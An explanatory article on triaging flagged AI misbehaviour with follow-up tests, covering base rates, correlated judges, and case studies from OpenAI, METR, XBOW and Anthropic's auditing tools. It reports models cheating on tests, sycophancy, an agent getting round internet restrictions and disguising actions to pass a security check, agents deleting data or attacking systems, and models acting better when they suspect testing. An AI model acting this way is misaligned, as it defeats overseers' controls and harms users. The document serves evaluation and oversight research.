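# Triaging flagged behaviours in deployed AI systems with automated follow-up testing

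## What a flag is and what a follow-up test must settle

Companies that offer AI chatbots, or AI agents that write code and send email on a user's behalf, keep monitoring these systems after release. Tests before release cover only the situations the testers thought of, and customers create others. An AI system may also behave quite differently on two occasions with the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

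Monitoring deployed AI systems produces reports that something may have gone wrong. For example, a customer complains that a chatbot invented a refund policy, or a program that scans agents' logs marks a session in which an agent seems to have switched off a safeguard. A large service can easily produce more reports than its staff can investigate, so somebody has to triage them, which means sorting them into those to confirm, those to dismiss and those that need more work, with the urgent ones first.

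A flag is a report that a particular output or action may be a problem. Flags come from users, testers and monitors, which are automated systems (often language models themselves) that read transcripts of an AI's runs. A transcript is the full record of a run, including the messages, the calls to outside tools and, where the developer has access to it, the reasoning the AI writes out before it answers. A judge is a model or program that decides whether a single transcript shows one specified behaviour, whereas a monitor looks through all the transcripts for anything suspicious. The same model can do both jobs.

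A follow-up test is a new run of the system, or a check of its records, designed to confirm or dismiss a flag. Giving the same transcript to another judge takes less work, but it adds another opinion without adding new facts.

### One flag, four questions

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant with access to its mailbox. An employee asks it to prepare a reply to a client who disputes an invoice. An hour later the client answers a message that nobody in the firm remembers approving, and the employee files a flag, reporting that the assistant sent an email without permission.

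The question of the event is whether the flagged behaviour happened, and here it is easy to answer. The mail server keeps a log, and the transcript shows whether the assistant called the "send" function and whether anybody had told it to. If a colleague sent the email instead, the flag is false and the investigation can stop.

To find out whether the behaviour recurs, the firm's software supplier can give the assistant the same request, say 20 times, in a copy of the mailbox with no connection to real clients. The assistant might send the message unasked in 3 of the 20 runs, or in none, though 20 runs may be too few to tell. Failing to reproduce the behaviour would not change the fact that the client received the email.

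Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use requires a sample of real sessions. The figure of three runs in 20 comes from one request in one mailbox, and most customers never ask for anything of the kind. Even if the assistant sends mail unasked in only one session out of 50,000, a service with ten million sessions a day would send 200 unapproved emails daily.

A follow-up test must also settle why the behaviour happens. The assistant may have treated the employee's "please deal with this" as permission, or the supplier's standing instructions may tell it to finish tasks without asking. Changing one of these at a time and rerunning the request can show which one caused the behaviour, and so who has to fix what.

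The answers can come apart in any combination, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one question and reporting another. A developer who cannot reproduce a complaint closes it as though the event had never taken place. A tester who gets bad behaviour in 90% of runs of a scenario of his own making finds the figure quoted as if it described ordinary customers. (There is also the awkward matter of which other requests count as the same case.)

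### Why most flags are false

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even a good monitor's flags can be mostly wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, and a monitor catches 99% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 bad transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flags staff receive are real.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) set out the same figures as a puzzle about a medical test, then applied the reasoning to alarms for computer break-ins. He imagined an installation that logged a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector missed no intrusions, two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a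 system. The same is true in the example above, where catching all 100 bad transcripts would add only one real flag, whereas cutting the share of other transcripts wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise the proportion of real flags from 1% to 9%. He also believed, but did not test, that a guard who gets mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all of them.

The 1% is an assumption, and at least one real monitor raises far fewer flags. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations had triggered alerts of moderate severity. That is roughly one in 10,000 at most, few enough for people to read. Many of these alerts came from staff who were provoking the system on purpose. The count leaves out any bad sessions that the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor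 had flagged everything that employees reported separately, which is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they happen to notice.

The alternative is to keep a sensitive monitor and run a follow-up test on each behaviour it flags. Suppose the test confirms 80% of the real flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
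| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Confirmed by the follow-up test | 79 | 200 | 28% |

People now have about 280 cases to read instead of 10,100. At 15 minutes each, that takes 70 hours instead of 2,500. However, the test wrongly dismissed about 20 real cases. That is acceptable if they were instances of excessive praise. But if they were attempts to copy out customer data, the time saved doesn't justify missing them, and the operator should prefer a test that dismisses fewer cases and leaves more to read.

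Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result using odds. Before any check, the odds that a transcript is bad are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by 99 (the monitor's 99% divided by its 1%), which gives about 1 to 101. A confirmation multiplies them by 40 (80% divided by 2%), which gives 40 to 101, or 28%. Another test of the same quality would multiply the odds by 40 again and raise that to 94%, but it would miss 16 more real cases.

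### When both stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the follow-up test's errors are independent of the monitor's. Harmless transcripts that the monitor flagged must be no more likely than other harmless transcripts to produce a false positive on the test.

There is good reason to doubt that the 2% error rate holds for the 9,999 false flags. These are the service's most misleading harmless transcripts, such as a novelist's villain explaining his plan or a security team's drill. If the rate was measured on ordinary transcripts, it is too low for these. Suppose the follow-up test always repeats the misreading behind a tenth of the false flags and wrongly confirms 2% of the rest. Then about 1,180 false flags survive alongside the 79 real ones, and the share of real cases drops from 28% to 6%. A test that confirmed false flags as often as real ones would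 leave the share at 1%, however many cases it removed.

Evidence on language models as judges suggests that a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied a two-stage arrangement in which a cheap classifier decides the cases it is confident about and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. They compared both kinds of judge with human verdicts on 5,003 grading decisions. Where one of the classifiers was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The two-stage arrangements saved money, but none beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The graded material included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, so the size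 of the effect may well differ for transcripts of misbehaving agents.

Taking a vote among several models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from three companies to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The paper calculates the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, ten judges built from smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, provide as much information as about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models provide as much as 1.4.

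Studies disagree on whether it helps to get the second opinion from a different company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make the same errors more often than models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference on their main dataset, with an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one. Pairing a leading model with a small one gave a much lower correlation (0.07), so the best partner for a very capable judge may be a weaker one if the goal is independence. The three leading models together were still more accurate than a mixed panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

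Among the bad transcripts, a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor overlooks never reaches the follow-up test, and no figure in the table would show it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating AI systems that write software, therefore recommends sampling unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. The sampling will find little if the judge is the same model as the monitor, because the two share blind spots.

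### Findings that come with proof

Computer security teams have long dealt with false reports, and for many kinds of bug they can check a report without a judge. The report includes an input that anyone can replay, and a test oracle (a rule or program that reliably tells a pass from a failure) determines whether the replay reproduces the bug.

XBOW is a company whose AI agents search software for security holes. Dolan-Gavitt explained how the company checks their findings in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. XBOW plants a long random string somewhere outsiders shouldn't be able to read, such as a private file or a database record. An agent that claims to have found a way in must submit the string, and ordinary code compares it with the original. A match proves that the agent reached the protected place, because the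 string is too long to guess.

XBOW found that asking a model whether a security hole is real produces very high rates of false positives. Dolan-Gavitt blamed the base rate, using the same medical puzzle that Axelsson had used. Real holes are rare, so a slightly unreliable judge yields mostly false findings. Letting the agent run commands to check its own work did not solve the problem. One agent produced a password file as proof, but because of a misplaced quotation mark, the file came from the agent's own machine.

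Agents also found ways to satisfy the checking code without finding a security hole. This happened three times with a check that relied on a web browser's behaviour instead of a planted string, each time because the code accepted too much. The designers must also choose how much evidence to demand, which is the same trade-off as the earlier choice between 2% and 80%. If an agent claims that outsiders can read any file on a server, XBOW can ask for the contents of one standard file or for a small program that fetches any file by name. The first option lets more false findings through, and the second rejects more real ones.

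Some home storage devices let their users read every file by design. On those devices, even a perfect match with the string proves only that a file was read, and a person still has to decide whether that was a fault. Dolan-Gavitt also conceded that models might one day be fit to verify their own findings. According to its more recent product description, XBOW still has independent validators confirm that each finding is reproducible.

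### Which AI behaviours allow such a check

Some AI misbehaviour leaves a trace that testers can check. If a flag claims that an agent deleted a file, someone can check whether the file is still there. A program can then repeat the task in a copy of the environment and count the deletions. Messages sent, payments made and settings changed can be checked the same way. Testers could also plant a string in a document that the agent has no reason to open, then search the agent's output for it.

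Deception is harder to establish because it requires showing both that a statement was false and that the model had the correct information but made the statement anyway. A log may settle the first part, for example if it shows that software tests failed after the agent reported that they had passed. The second part requires a judgement about why the model made the statement, since an honest mistake can look exactly the same in the log. With flattery, there is no comparable fact to look up. The praise is in the transcript, and the dispute is over whether the work deserved it.

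It makes sense to split a flag into the part a record can settle and the part that needs judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives roughly this advice to people who review an agent's work. It recommends attaching a test, replay or trace to every claim that allows one, marking the claims that still need an expert, and counting an explanation as evidence only if it makes such a check possible.

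Much of what practitioners told NIST concerns the part that needs judgement. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in the spring of 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They report that the correct answers needed to check a system's behaviour are often late, expensive or missing, that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with live systems, and that a model which recognises monitoring may behave better while it is being monitored. They list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", a complaint about the missing stage after the flag. The report collects opinions and measures nothing, and its evidence stops in mid-2025.

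### How much can hang on a verdict

A measurement from June 2026 shows what happens when the verdicts on a batch of flags can still be disputed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was trying to measure how capable OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was at software work. It uses the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

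GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore had many flagged runs, and the result depended on how it treated them.

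A flag can be upheld, dismissed or set aside, and the choice can change the estimated time horizon by a factor of more than twenty for the same model and the same runs. If the flags are upheld, the runs count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they are dismissed, the runs count as legitimate successes and the estimate is more than 270 hours. If they are set aside, the runs are left out and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

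Setting the doubtful cases aside gave the least precise estimate of the three, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It also suspects that the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so even a correct verdict on every flagged run would not show why the model cheated.

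## GPT-4o's flattery and OpenAI's long-running agent: warnings before there was a test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

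### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour by scoring its answers with a set of reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

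Before the release, OpenAI ran the update through fixed sets of test prompts, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, but some of them worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

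No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a model can also flatter people who mean no harm. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

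### Why the good results were no evidence

The testers had flagged a problem, but OpenAI dismissed the flag because its other tests looked good. Good results are evidence against a problem only if they are less likely when the problem exists than when it doesn't.

Suppose the testers' unease implied a 50% chance that the update was sycophantic. If sycophantic and sound models would each pass the offline evaluations 95% of the time, a pass leaves that chance unchanged. A good result in the A/B test may even have been evidence of sycophancy. If sycophantic updates please users in 80% of such tests and sound ones in 60%, a good result raises the chance of sycophancy from 50% to about 57%. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the shift follows from OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures,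 and the update's training had rewarded the model for earning them.

The flag was too vague to test as it stood, but OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations had bothered them and turned their answers into a specific claim, such as that the new version praised poor work more than the old one did. Because OpenAI still had the old version, it could have given both versions the same weak business plans and angry draft emails, then asked readers who didn't know which version was which to compare the replies.

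OpenAI said it would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates; it had said little about the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be minor.

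Giving testers' impressions more weight risks blocking good updates, a problem OpenAI does not discuss. GPT-4o had received five major updates in a year, and if testers felt uneasy about most of them, unease alone would be a poor reason to block one. OpenAI does not say how often testers had raised such doubts before. Neither account gives a figure for how much more often the updated model flattered people.

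The shorter account had blamed an overemphasis on short-term feedback and left out the testers' warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called that explanation "paper thin" in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. Willison (2025), a software developer, had also found it thin, but he welcomed the fuller account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

### The agent that kept trying

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when the company gave staff limited, monitored access to it, the model did things that none of the existing pre-release tests had captured.

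In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to publish them on a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. OpenAI soon took the submission down, but other contestants had already seen it and built on it. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and explained this openly in its comments to the user.

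OpenAI paused access to the model and says it used the observed failures to develop adversarial evaluations, which are tests that try to provoke the failure. It says these tests should match real use in the kind and length of task. It also found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. Staff got a better view of what the model was doing in long sessions, and a new monitor could pause a session after reviewing everything the model had done in it.

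Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. When OpenAI published its account, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention.

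OpenAI does not say how many new tests there are, how often the model failed them before and after retraining, or how many situations it replayed. The replays are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model attempted something wrong. OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat its earlier behaviour, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay in which it attempts nothing wrong does not test the safeguards.

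The cause is also in dispute. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the incidents, but doubted that forgetting instructions was the real problem. He thought the model put finishing the task above its instructions. The second incident supports his view, because the model stated that it was getting around a security check and so had not forgotten the check. Better memory could still explain some of the improvement in other cases.

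In both episodes, the model broke a rule that OpenAI had already written down. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. It also covers conflicting instructions, according to *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), written by an engineer who spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars. The paper examines the tests that OpenAI has published for the Model Spec. They include 47 prompts for the general rule on whose instructions come first, but none for the clause that applied to the contest or the two clauses on asking before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it uses unpublished tests for agents, so the real gap may be smaller.

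### What a test built from an incident can show

Incidents are a good source of tests because they include situations that test designers overlook. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, contains 92 records of safety failures in which no attacker supplied the trigger. It compares them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that all involve an attacker's hidden instruction, so an agent could pass every test without facing a situation like those in the 92 records.

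*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) automates the step from incident to test. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find news reports and company statements about an incident, check them against the most detailed source and record the reported cause. Another agent then builds an offline copy of the situation and a control that is identical except that it lacks that cause. A model from a different company reviews the build, and ordinary code checks whether harm occurred.

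For example, in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In ROGUE-AI's copy of the incident, the agent wipes the live data if it runs the test suite, whereas in the control the suite uses a temporary database. Current models destroyed the data in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence about the cause, because nothing else differed.

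The system built 108 such replications from 96 incidents, at $3.28 each, and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. Across five current models, the reported mistake occurred in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause blamed for it was present, and in at most 1% of control runs. These rates come from staged hazards and are not estimates of how often the mistakes occur in ordinary work. A developer can rerun the whole collection on a new model for between $0.54 and $47, cheap enough to do before every release. OpenAI describes no comparable controls for its own incident tests.

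### Learning the test instead of the lesson

A failed incident test gives the developer something to fix, but a pass is harder to interpret once the developer has trained the model to avoid that failure. The model may have learned to respect limits on its authority, or only to behave well in situations that resemble the known incidents. It would pass either way, so a pass doesn't show which it learned. The GPT-4o evaluations had the same fault, although unlike the new test, they didn't measure the right behaviour.

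In ROGUE-AI, warnings worked best when they named the specific hazard. When Wang and colleagues followed each tool's output with a note naming the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for one of them. Harm stayed between 83% and 98% with a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, and restating the general rule also left most of the harm in place. This fix therefore requires someone to know about the hazard in advance.

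The engineer objected that OpenAI's replay stayed tied to the known incidents. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* proposes listing the features that matter, such as where an instruction came from, whether the action is reversible and how far into a run the conflict arises. Three sources of instructions, two degrees of reversibility and three points in the run already give 18 combinations, and the contest incident covers only one. A program would generate random scenarios for every combination. Developers would train on some scenarios and keep others back for testing, so that a model could not pass because it had trained on the same scenario. The author concedes that this would not stop a model deliberately trying to defeat the tests.

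OpenAI answered in July that better results on the incident tests had led to safer behaviour in real use. Behaviour in real use is the right kind of evidence because it includes situations the tests don't cover. But OpenAI published no figures, and it introduced the new monitoring at the same time as the retraining, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to either one. The company also said that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with limited, monitored use.

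OpenAI gave a fuller answer in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September. One of the tests in the report grew out of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The test gives the model very hard hacking problems and includes a tempting shortcut in the surrounding system, which the model is not supposed to attack. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises of this kind to target the test, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks. It built two further tests only after training had ended.

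| Test | Origin | GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved | GPT-6 Astra misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in a hacking problem | Hugging Face incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| Improper instructions on a message board | Drew on the same incident | 52% | 0% |
| Refusal by an automatic reviewer | Built after training | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings and access errors at work | Built after training | 64% | 19% |
| Office tasks, no policy on asking first | General workplace test | 18.8% | 3.4% |
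| Office tasks, with that policy | General workplace test | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The drop from 64% to 19% is decent evidence that Astra learned something general, because nobody could have trained it on a test that did not yet exist. But Astra still fails at times on the broader tests, even though it never failed either test linked to the incident. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, told readers not to be encouraged by such zero failure rates. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he compared OpenAI's approach to "whack-a-mole", saying it fixes specific behaviours but leaves the underlying drives alone.

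*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, makes the same argument from the uneven results. It describes the improvement on workplace tasks as only two- to threefold, which matches the figures with the policy on asking first, but the improvement without that policy is more than fivefold. The tests also differ in difficulty and stakes, so the results would be somewhat uneven even if the model had learned a general lesson.

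The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own simulation of the summer's incidents, and in some runs Astra attacked systems outside its task. The forum post gives a rate of up to 12% where the rules on internet access were ambiguous. So OpenAI's result of zero did not hold in another team's simulation of similar events. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it might act differently if it believed the setting was real. The same suspicion weakens OpenAI's result, since in about half of its runs on the shortcut test Astra wrote about how it would be graded. OpenAI says the result does not establish how the model would behave elsewhere.

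### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Tests built from incidents cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. The Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If testers watch 2,000 sessions and find 12 kinds of failure, six of them only once, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. In a service with ten million sessions a day, roughly 30,000 would contain a failure that no test yet covers.

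Developers tend to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks low enough, so they are likely to stop on a lucky reading. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer picks a tolerance ε, say 0.1%, and an acceptable risk of error α, say 5%. Testing stops at the first time *T* when the upper limit falls below ε. The method guarantees that P(*R* < ε) ≥ 1 − α, where *R* is the true chance at time *T* that the next session shows a new kind of failure. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking.

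The guarantee requires sessions that represent real use, or a known correction for the difference. A collection of past incidents meets neither condition, so a developer needs ordinary sessions as well. Retraining also changes what the model may do, so the earlier count no longer describes the new version. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure, although Li and colleagues allow for a cheap, imperfect judge backed by some reliable labels. OpenAI had real sessions from its A/B test in April 2025, but the test measured whether users liked the replies, and many users liked being flattered.

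## Anthropic's auditing agents: generating tests for planted behaviours

The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update had no test for what bothered them. A researcher writing a test by hand has to invent situations, run the model through them and read the results, and few flags justify that much time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been building auditing agents to do this work. These are AI systems that design scenarios and run them on another AI system, the target model. Anthropic described three such agents in July 2025 and has since released several auditing tools for anyone to use.

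To check whether an auditing agent works, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore deliberately give a model a quirk, called a planted behaviour, and see whether the agent finds it. The agent can miss the planted behaviour or report one that doesn't exist. Most of Anthropic's experiments counted only the misses, but false reports matter at least as much for triage, since most flags are false.

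### Testing for a behaviour that somebody has described

Suppose a user flags that a model gives way whenever someone contradicts it, even when the model is right. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool of the same name that turns a short description like this into a set of tests. They tried it on ten planted behaviours, including excessive deference to users.

The work has four stages. First, a language model reads the description and writes a longer account of what the behaviour would look like. For deference, the account might specify whether dropping a correct point out of politeness counts, or only endorsing a falsehood. Second, the model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the target. In one, a man who claims to be a pharmacist might insist that a dangerous mix of medicines is safe. (Both examples are invented.)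 Third, a model plays the user and simulates any tools the target calls, trying to elicit the behaviour until it appears or the conversation reaches its length limit. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set. The elicitation rate is the share of runs in which the behaviour appears, defined here as a score of 7 or more.

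An elicitation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how deferential an ordinary model would be in the same conversations. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the process on two versions of one Claude model, a baseline and a version with a standing instruction to defer to users. Neither the model playing the user nor the judge could see the instruction. Each version went through 50 conversations, and the team repeated the whole exercise three times. The baseline report described low risk and strong resistance to social pressure. The report on the planted version found that appeals to authority and social pressure reliably triggered deference on many subjects.

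Bloom distinguished the planted version from the baseline for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the baseline promoted itself about as much as the planted version.

The baseline runs also show roughly what happens when somebody submits a false flag, because Bloom was testing for behaviours that nobody had planted. Its result for deference was correct. But for four of the ten behaviours (self-promotion, flattery, emotional bonding and writing code that only passes the tests), the report on the baseline described a notable problem. It rated emotional bonding as concerning in 40% of conversations. Self-promotion was a real habit of the baseline model. The other three may be real habits too, or they may be false reports, and the experiment can't show which. The experiment shows that Bloom can rank two versions of a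 model, which is what OpenAI needed in April 2025, but it doesn't measure how often Bloom reports a behaviour that is absent.

The judge's accuracy affects both kinds of error. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same ordering as the humans), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was best for the lowest and highest scores, which helps when the verdict depends on a threshold. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or only three or four each, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the judge scores deference in particular. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably favoured those models. Any remaining errors in the judge's scores will affect the elicitation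 rate unless someone corrects for them.

The choice of model to play the user can also cause a test to miss a real behaviour. When GPT-5 played the user, a model with a planted habit of growing more enthusiastic over a conversation scored only about one point above the baseline, compared with about six points when other models played the user. Someone who saw only the GPT-5 result might have dismissed a correct flag.

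Anthropic's evaluation agent of July 2025 had attempted the same job with less structure, writing and running its own test code. The researchers ran it five times on each of ten models with planted behaviours, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished the planted model from the baseline. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, it had trouble with self-promotion and research sandbagging (quietly doing poor work on AI safety research) because they are subtle. It also had trouble with code written only to pass the tests, because that behaviour is hard to provoke. Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of notes for a reading group, lists mistakes that a junior researcher might also make, such as using too many measures, too few samples and unrealistic prompts. Bloom succeeded with two of the three difficult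 behaviours, so its fixed stages may have helped, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Bloom can show whether a flagged behaviour recurs, but not how often customers encounter it. A model simulates the tools' responses, so no real files are deleted. Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom a poor choice for checking whether code works or an agent finished a task, but a good one for testing for sycophancy, bias and deception. It is therefore useful for flags that can't be settled by checking a log or running a replay.

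### Looking for behaviour that nobody has described

Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which attacks a system to find its faults, had a harder job because nobody told it which behaviour to look for. Anthropic built it to audit its Claude 4 models and tested it on ten models with planted behaviours. Boyer reports that it started from 255 short instructions, each suggesting a line of attack, and ran each twice. A filter then picked the 60 most concerning conversations.

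The agent uncovered seven of the ten behaviours. VentureBeat reports that it struggled with the same behaviours as the evaluation agent did. Boyer's notes suggest this was partly because the coding problems it set were not very hard. A model that can solve a problem honestly has little reason to fake the solution, so a test for faked solutions needs problems that are impossible or nearly so. According to the notes, the agent also sometimes used the target's standing instructions to uncover the behaviour. Those instructions contained the planted behaviour, so some of the seven successes may have come from reading them.

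This experiment measured only missed behaviours, and Anthropic's headline result does not include the number of false leads among the selected conversations. A person still had to read those conversations, so the red-teaming agent was in effect producing new flags to triage.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) made this kind of agent available to outside researchers. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language, for example that the target works for a hospital and finds a memo about how its managers monitor it. An auditing agent then invents the files and messages for the scenario and talks to the target. If the target refuses a request, the agent can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge scores each transcript on 36 scales, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts. Anthropic recommends using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it.

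Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 such descriptions and found several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and attempts to evade oversight. None of these models had a planted behaviour, so the exercise couldn't measure how often Petri missed a behaviour or reported one falsely. Anthropic acknowledges that the judge overlooks some subtle cases and flags some harmless ones. When the judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

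A test scenario can itself create the behaviour that gets flagged. Some models, working as agents inside a fictional company, found evidence of wrongdoing and reported it to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers then changed one feature at a time, including how independently the model worked, whether the company's leaders were involved and whether there was any wrongdoing. A few models still tried to report a company for pouring clean water into the sea, although the documents stated that the water was harmless. Anthropic suspects that these models were playing a part in what looked like a story. In such a case, the judge can be right about the transcript, but the flag is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

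The target may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Petri's simulated users were easy to spot because they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a program that sends implausible messages back to the agent for rewriting before the target sees them. Anthropic also revised its old scenario descriptions and added 70 new ones. Together, the program and the revised descriptions cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

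To make the tests more realistic, Anthropic had moved the temptations to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material, but some targets then never noticed them. A low score could therefore mean that the model resisted a temptation or that it overlooked it, and only someone who reads the transcript can tell which.

Borrowing material from real deployments is another way to make the tests convincing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's agent real standing instructions, tool definitions and code to use when testing for cheating on tasks. This raised their measure of how well the transcripts pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change the rate of cheating. That is somewhat reassuring about earlier results for this behaviour, though most transcripts evidently still looked artificial.

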